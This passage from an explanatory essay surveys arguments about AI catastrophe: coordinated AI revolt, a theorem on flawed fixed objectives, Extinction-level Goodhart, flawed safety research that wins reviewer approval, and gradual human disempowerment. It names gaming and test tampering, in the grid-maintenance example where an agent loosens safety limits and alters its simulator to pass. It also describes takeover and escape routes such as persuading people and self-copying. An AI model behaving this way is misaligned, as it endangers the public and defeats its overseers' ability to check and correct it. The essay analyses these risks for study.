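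However, the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose. If good behaviour was worth 95 percent as much to them as a successful revolt, and a failed revolt was worth nothing, they would need to be more than 95 percent sure of success to gain by revolting. Reporting a revolt might also benefit them more than joining it. Developers could make a shared flaw less likely by training systems in different ways. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their probability at "tens of percent".

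He thought that if the problem was real, researchers would probably see clear evidence of it beforehand. The Hugging Face attack, three years later, looks like such evidence. But he shared Cotra's worry that punishing small failures might teach a system to misbehave only on a scale that nobody could correct.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

Some researchers have tried to prove that a capable system with a flawed objective will cause a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. One example is a reward for curing cancer, which people can offer without knowing how to cure it. Imitating people is not a consequentialist objective, because it scores the agent's actions directly.

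They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The power company rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, because the company would reject its code. The company can forbid both tricks once it knows about them, but it can't list every possible trick in advance.

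In the mathematical model, a designer fixes the objective, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. An agent that acts at random achieves very little, so people keep roughly what they have now. An agent that skilfully pursues a randomly chosen objective turns the world into something almost worthless to people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines.

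They prove that an objective can avoid catastrophe only if the amount of information it contains about the designer's wishes, in bits, is at least

(1 / p) × D, where D = v log₂(v / u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − u))

Here v is the safety threshold and u is roughly the value of pursuing a random objective, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. D grows as u approaches zero, which happens when safe outcomes are rare. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

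The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Describing one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to describe others. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent would have to go through about a million safe ones, on average, to find one it could bring about.

If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human wishes, but it isn't obviously out of reach for companies that train models on many terabytes of text. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. For D to be that large, u would have to be extraordinarily close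 to zero, and the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are more structured, so someone who knows why one blackout is bad can judge thousands of others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real systems probably generalise in ways that fit neither assumption.

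The result also assumes that the agent gets all its information about the objective at the start and that it explicitly maximises that objective. Both assumptions limit what the result implies for today's AI. A designer who keeps correcting the objective, or an agent that asks when it is unsure, needs less information at the start. Companies also usually train a model for a limited time and then stop changing it, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Whether it acts as if it were depends on the aims training has given it.

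The theorem also assumes much of what the DSA debate is about. People who might switch the agent off are part of its environment, so an agent that can carry out the best plan in that environment has already accounted for them. The result therefore gives more support to the claim that a catastrophe can happen without a desire for power than to the claim that it can happen without a decisive lead. The grid example is better evidence for the second claim, because that agent could cause a blackout without being able to defeat anyone.

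Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little the designer can communicate, there is some objective that would leave people better off than random behaviour if the agent pursued it up to a certain point. In the city example, the agent would move two units and stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. But by the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that a particular limit was low enough.

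### Why such claims are hard to test

Goodhart's law, an observation from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider an extreme version, the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, and they take no position on whether it is true or whether anyone could build an agent that powerful. They ask what a mathematical model would need to contain to test the argument for the hypothesis.

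They explain their method with a rocket. Bob thinks that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their disagreement, however accurate it is in other ways. The argument for extinction depends on four features of the real world, so a useful model would need all of them:

- **Human values are hard to define.** A model in which the agent simply chooses between "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty.
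- **The agent can take almost anything apart** and use it as a resource.
- **Humanity can die out.** In the boat-racing game described earlier, the boat can crash, but nothing in the game represents extinction.
- **The agent can get round restrictions**, for example by persuading people, copying itself, breaking the restriction physically or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

Each feature complicates the model, and a model with all four might be too complicated to solve. The city with two goods is easy to solve but lacks nearly all of these features. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is much more general, but it represents human welfare as a number attached to each outcome and doesn't describe how an agent would escape restrictions.

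Experiments have a different problem, because a realistic one might require building the kind of system people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to assess the danger of extinction from AI, whether or not that danger is real. That is a good reason to distrust very confident claims on either side. But researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as whether stronger systems exploit a flawed score more than weaker ones.

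### Safety research that only looks good

Developers could have AI systems help solve all these problems. But if they reward an AI for safety research that human reviewers approve, they are measuring approval when they want the research to be correct.

Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals for making future systems safe, and 10 of them are sound. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound proposals and 20 percent of the flawed ones, so they approve 9 sound and 18 flawed proposals, and a third of the approved work is sound. Training on the reviewers' decisions then makes the AI's flawed proposals more convincing, and reviewers approve 80 percent of them. They now approve 9 sound and 72 flawed proposals, which is three times as many as before, but only 11 percent of them are sound.

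The AI doesn't have to be plotting anything, or even know that its proposals are flawed. The harm would come later, if the company used an approved but flawed method to decide whether its next model was safe. The company might then trust a misaligned model and put it in charge of the next round of safety research.

This problem is more serious when reviewers can't check the AI's claims. If an AI claims to have found a way past a safeguard, they can try it, but they may have no independent way to check a claimed proof that another model has no hidden aims. Reviewers can measure their own reliability by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the rest. In the example, this would show that they were approving 80 percent of bad work, but only if the planted flaws were as well hidden as the AI's own.

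### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to function. A government that relies on taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't neglect all of them for long.

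AI that replaced human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies and ran its police force with machines would have little to fear from a general strike. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in the others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money persuading voters and politicians to let them replace more. All of this could happen even if no AI systems conspired and each did exactly what its owner asked.

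Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. This is relative disempowerment, because people's total income doubles but they no longer control how 94 percent of the money is spent. If AI-run businesses then bid up the prices of land and energy fivefold, people could afford less of both than before. Disempowerment becomes absolute if they can no longer meet their basic needs.

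People can hand work to machines without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to make decisions, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks people often infer too quickly that if AI gains power, humans lose it. His paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do things, from power to achieve things. A researcher who cures cancer gains the second kind, but so do the patients who recover. Even power over others can be harmless, as when a basketball team willingly follows its coach.

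Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek the power to achieve things, but gaining that power doesn't necessarily take anything from people. An AI has a reason to dominate people only if it also benefits from controlling them. Bales points out that it may benefit only within a certain range of ability. A weak system can't control people, while a very strong one may not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Like Barnett, he adds that trade might take fewer of an AI's resources than force.

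A very strong system could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they need. Bales thinks this is likely only if the system's goals extend over long periods and vast areas, so that more resources would always help achieve them. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong given Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions about such systems, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

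Bales mostly considers AI systems that actively seize power. In his notes, he allows that many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect as one system with an enormous goal, but he leaves that possibility for other work. Gradual disempowerment is one version of this. In the example of the twentyfold economy, before land and energy prices rise, people can still live well and no one has to dominate them, but they are largely disenfranchised.

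People may reasonably disagree about how bad that would be. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have almost no say in what happened there, but their society at home could still flourish. Some would consider that a catastrophe and others a good outcome.

### Would people notice in time?

A slow decline would give people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the decline. People who were losing their jobs and influence would probably organise to resist. The expectation of extremely powerful AI could also cause upheaval before anyone builds it, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička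 calls this a "social singularity".

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society drifts towards ruin without resisting. But even strong resistance can fail if it is badly aimed. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would mostly be badly directed because so few people would understand what was going wrong. A country that stopped using AI would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Small failures might not provide enough warning either, because if people fixed each one promptly, they might never see one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions. Patterns can also be harder to notice at the time than they seem afterwards, as OpenAI's researchers found before the Hugging Face attack.

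Kulveit and colleagues add that people would struggle to use one institution to rescue another. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs while companies used their growing wealth to change the state's policy and the voters' minds.

Handing work to AI would also become harder to reverse. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that doing so on a large scale would be like hiring 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humanity. People couldn't undo the change, because AIs that opposed undoing it would by then be doing nearly everything in the world.

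These replies are strongest late in the process. Earlier on, people still own the companies, choose the governments and can run most essential services without AI. The objection therefore depends on people acting while changing course is still fairly easy. Competition makes that difficult, because each country may keep automating for fear of the others even if all would rather slow down. An agreement they could enforce would remove much of that fear.

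Late resistance could itself be dangerous. Christiano expects many systems to fail together during a crisis, and suddenly trying to switch off the AI that ran a country's hospitals and power stations could be such a crisis.
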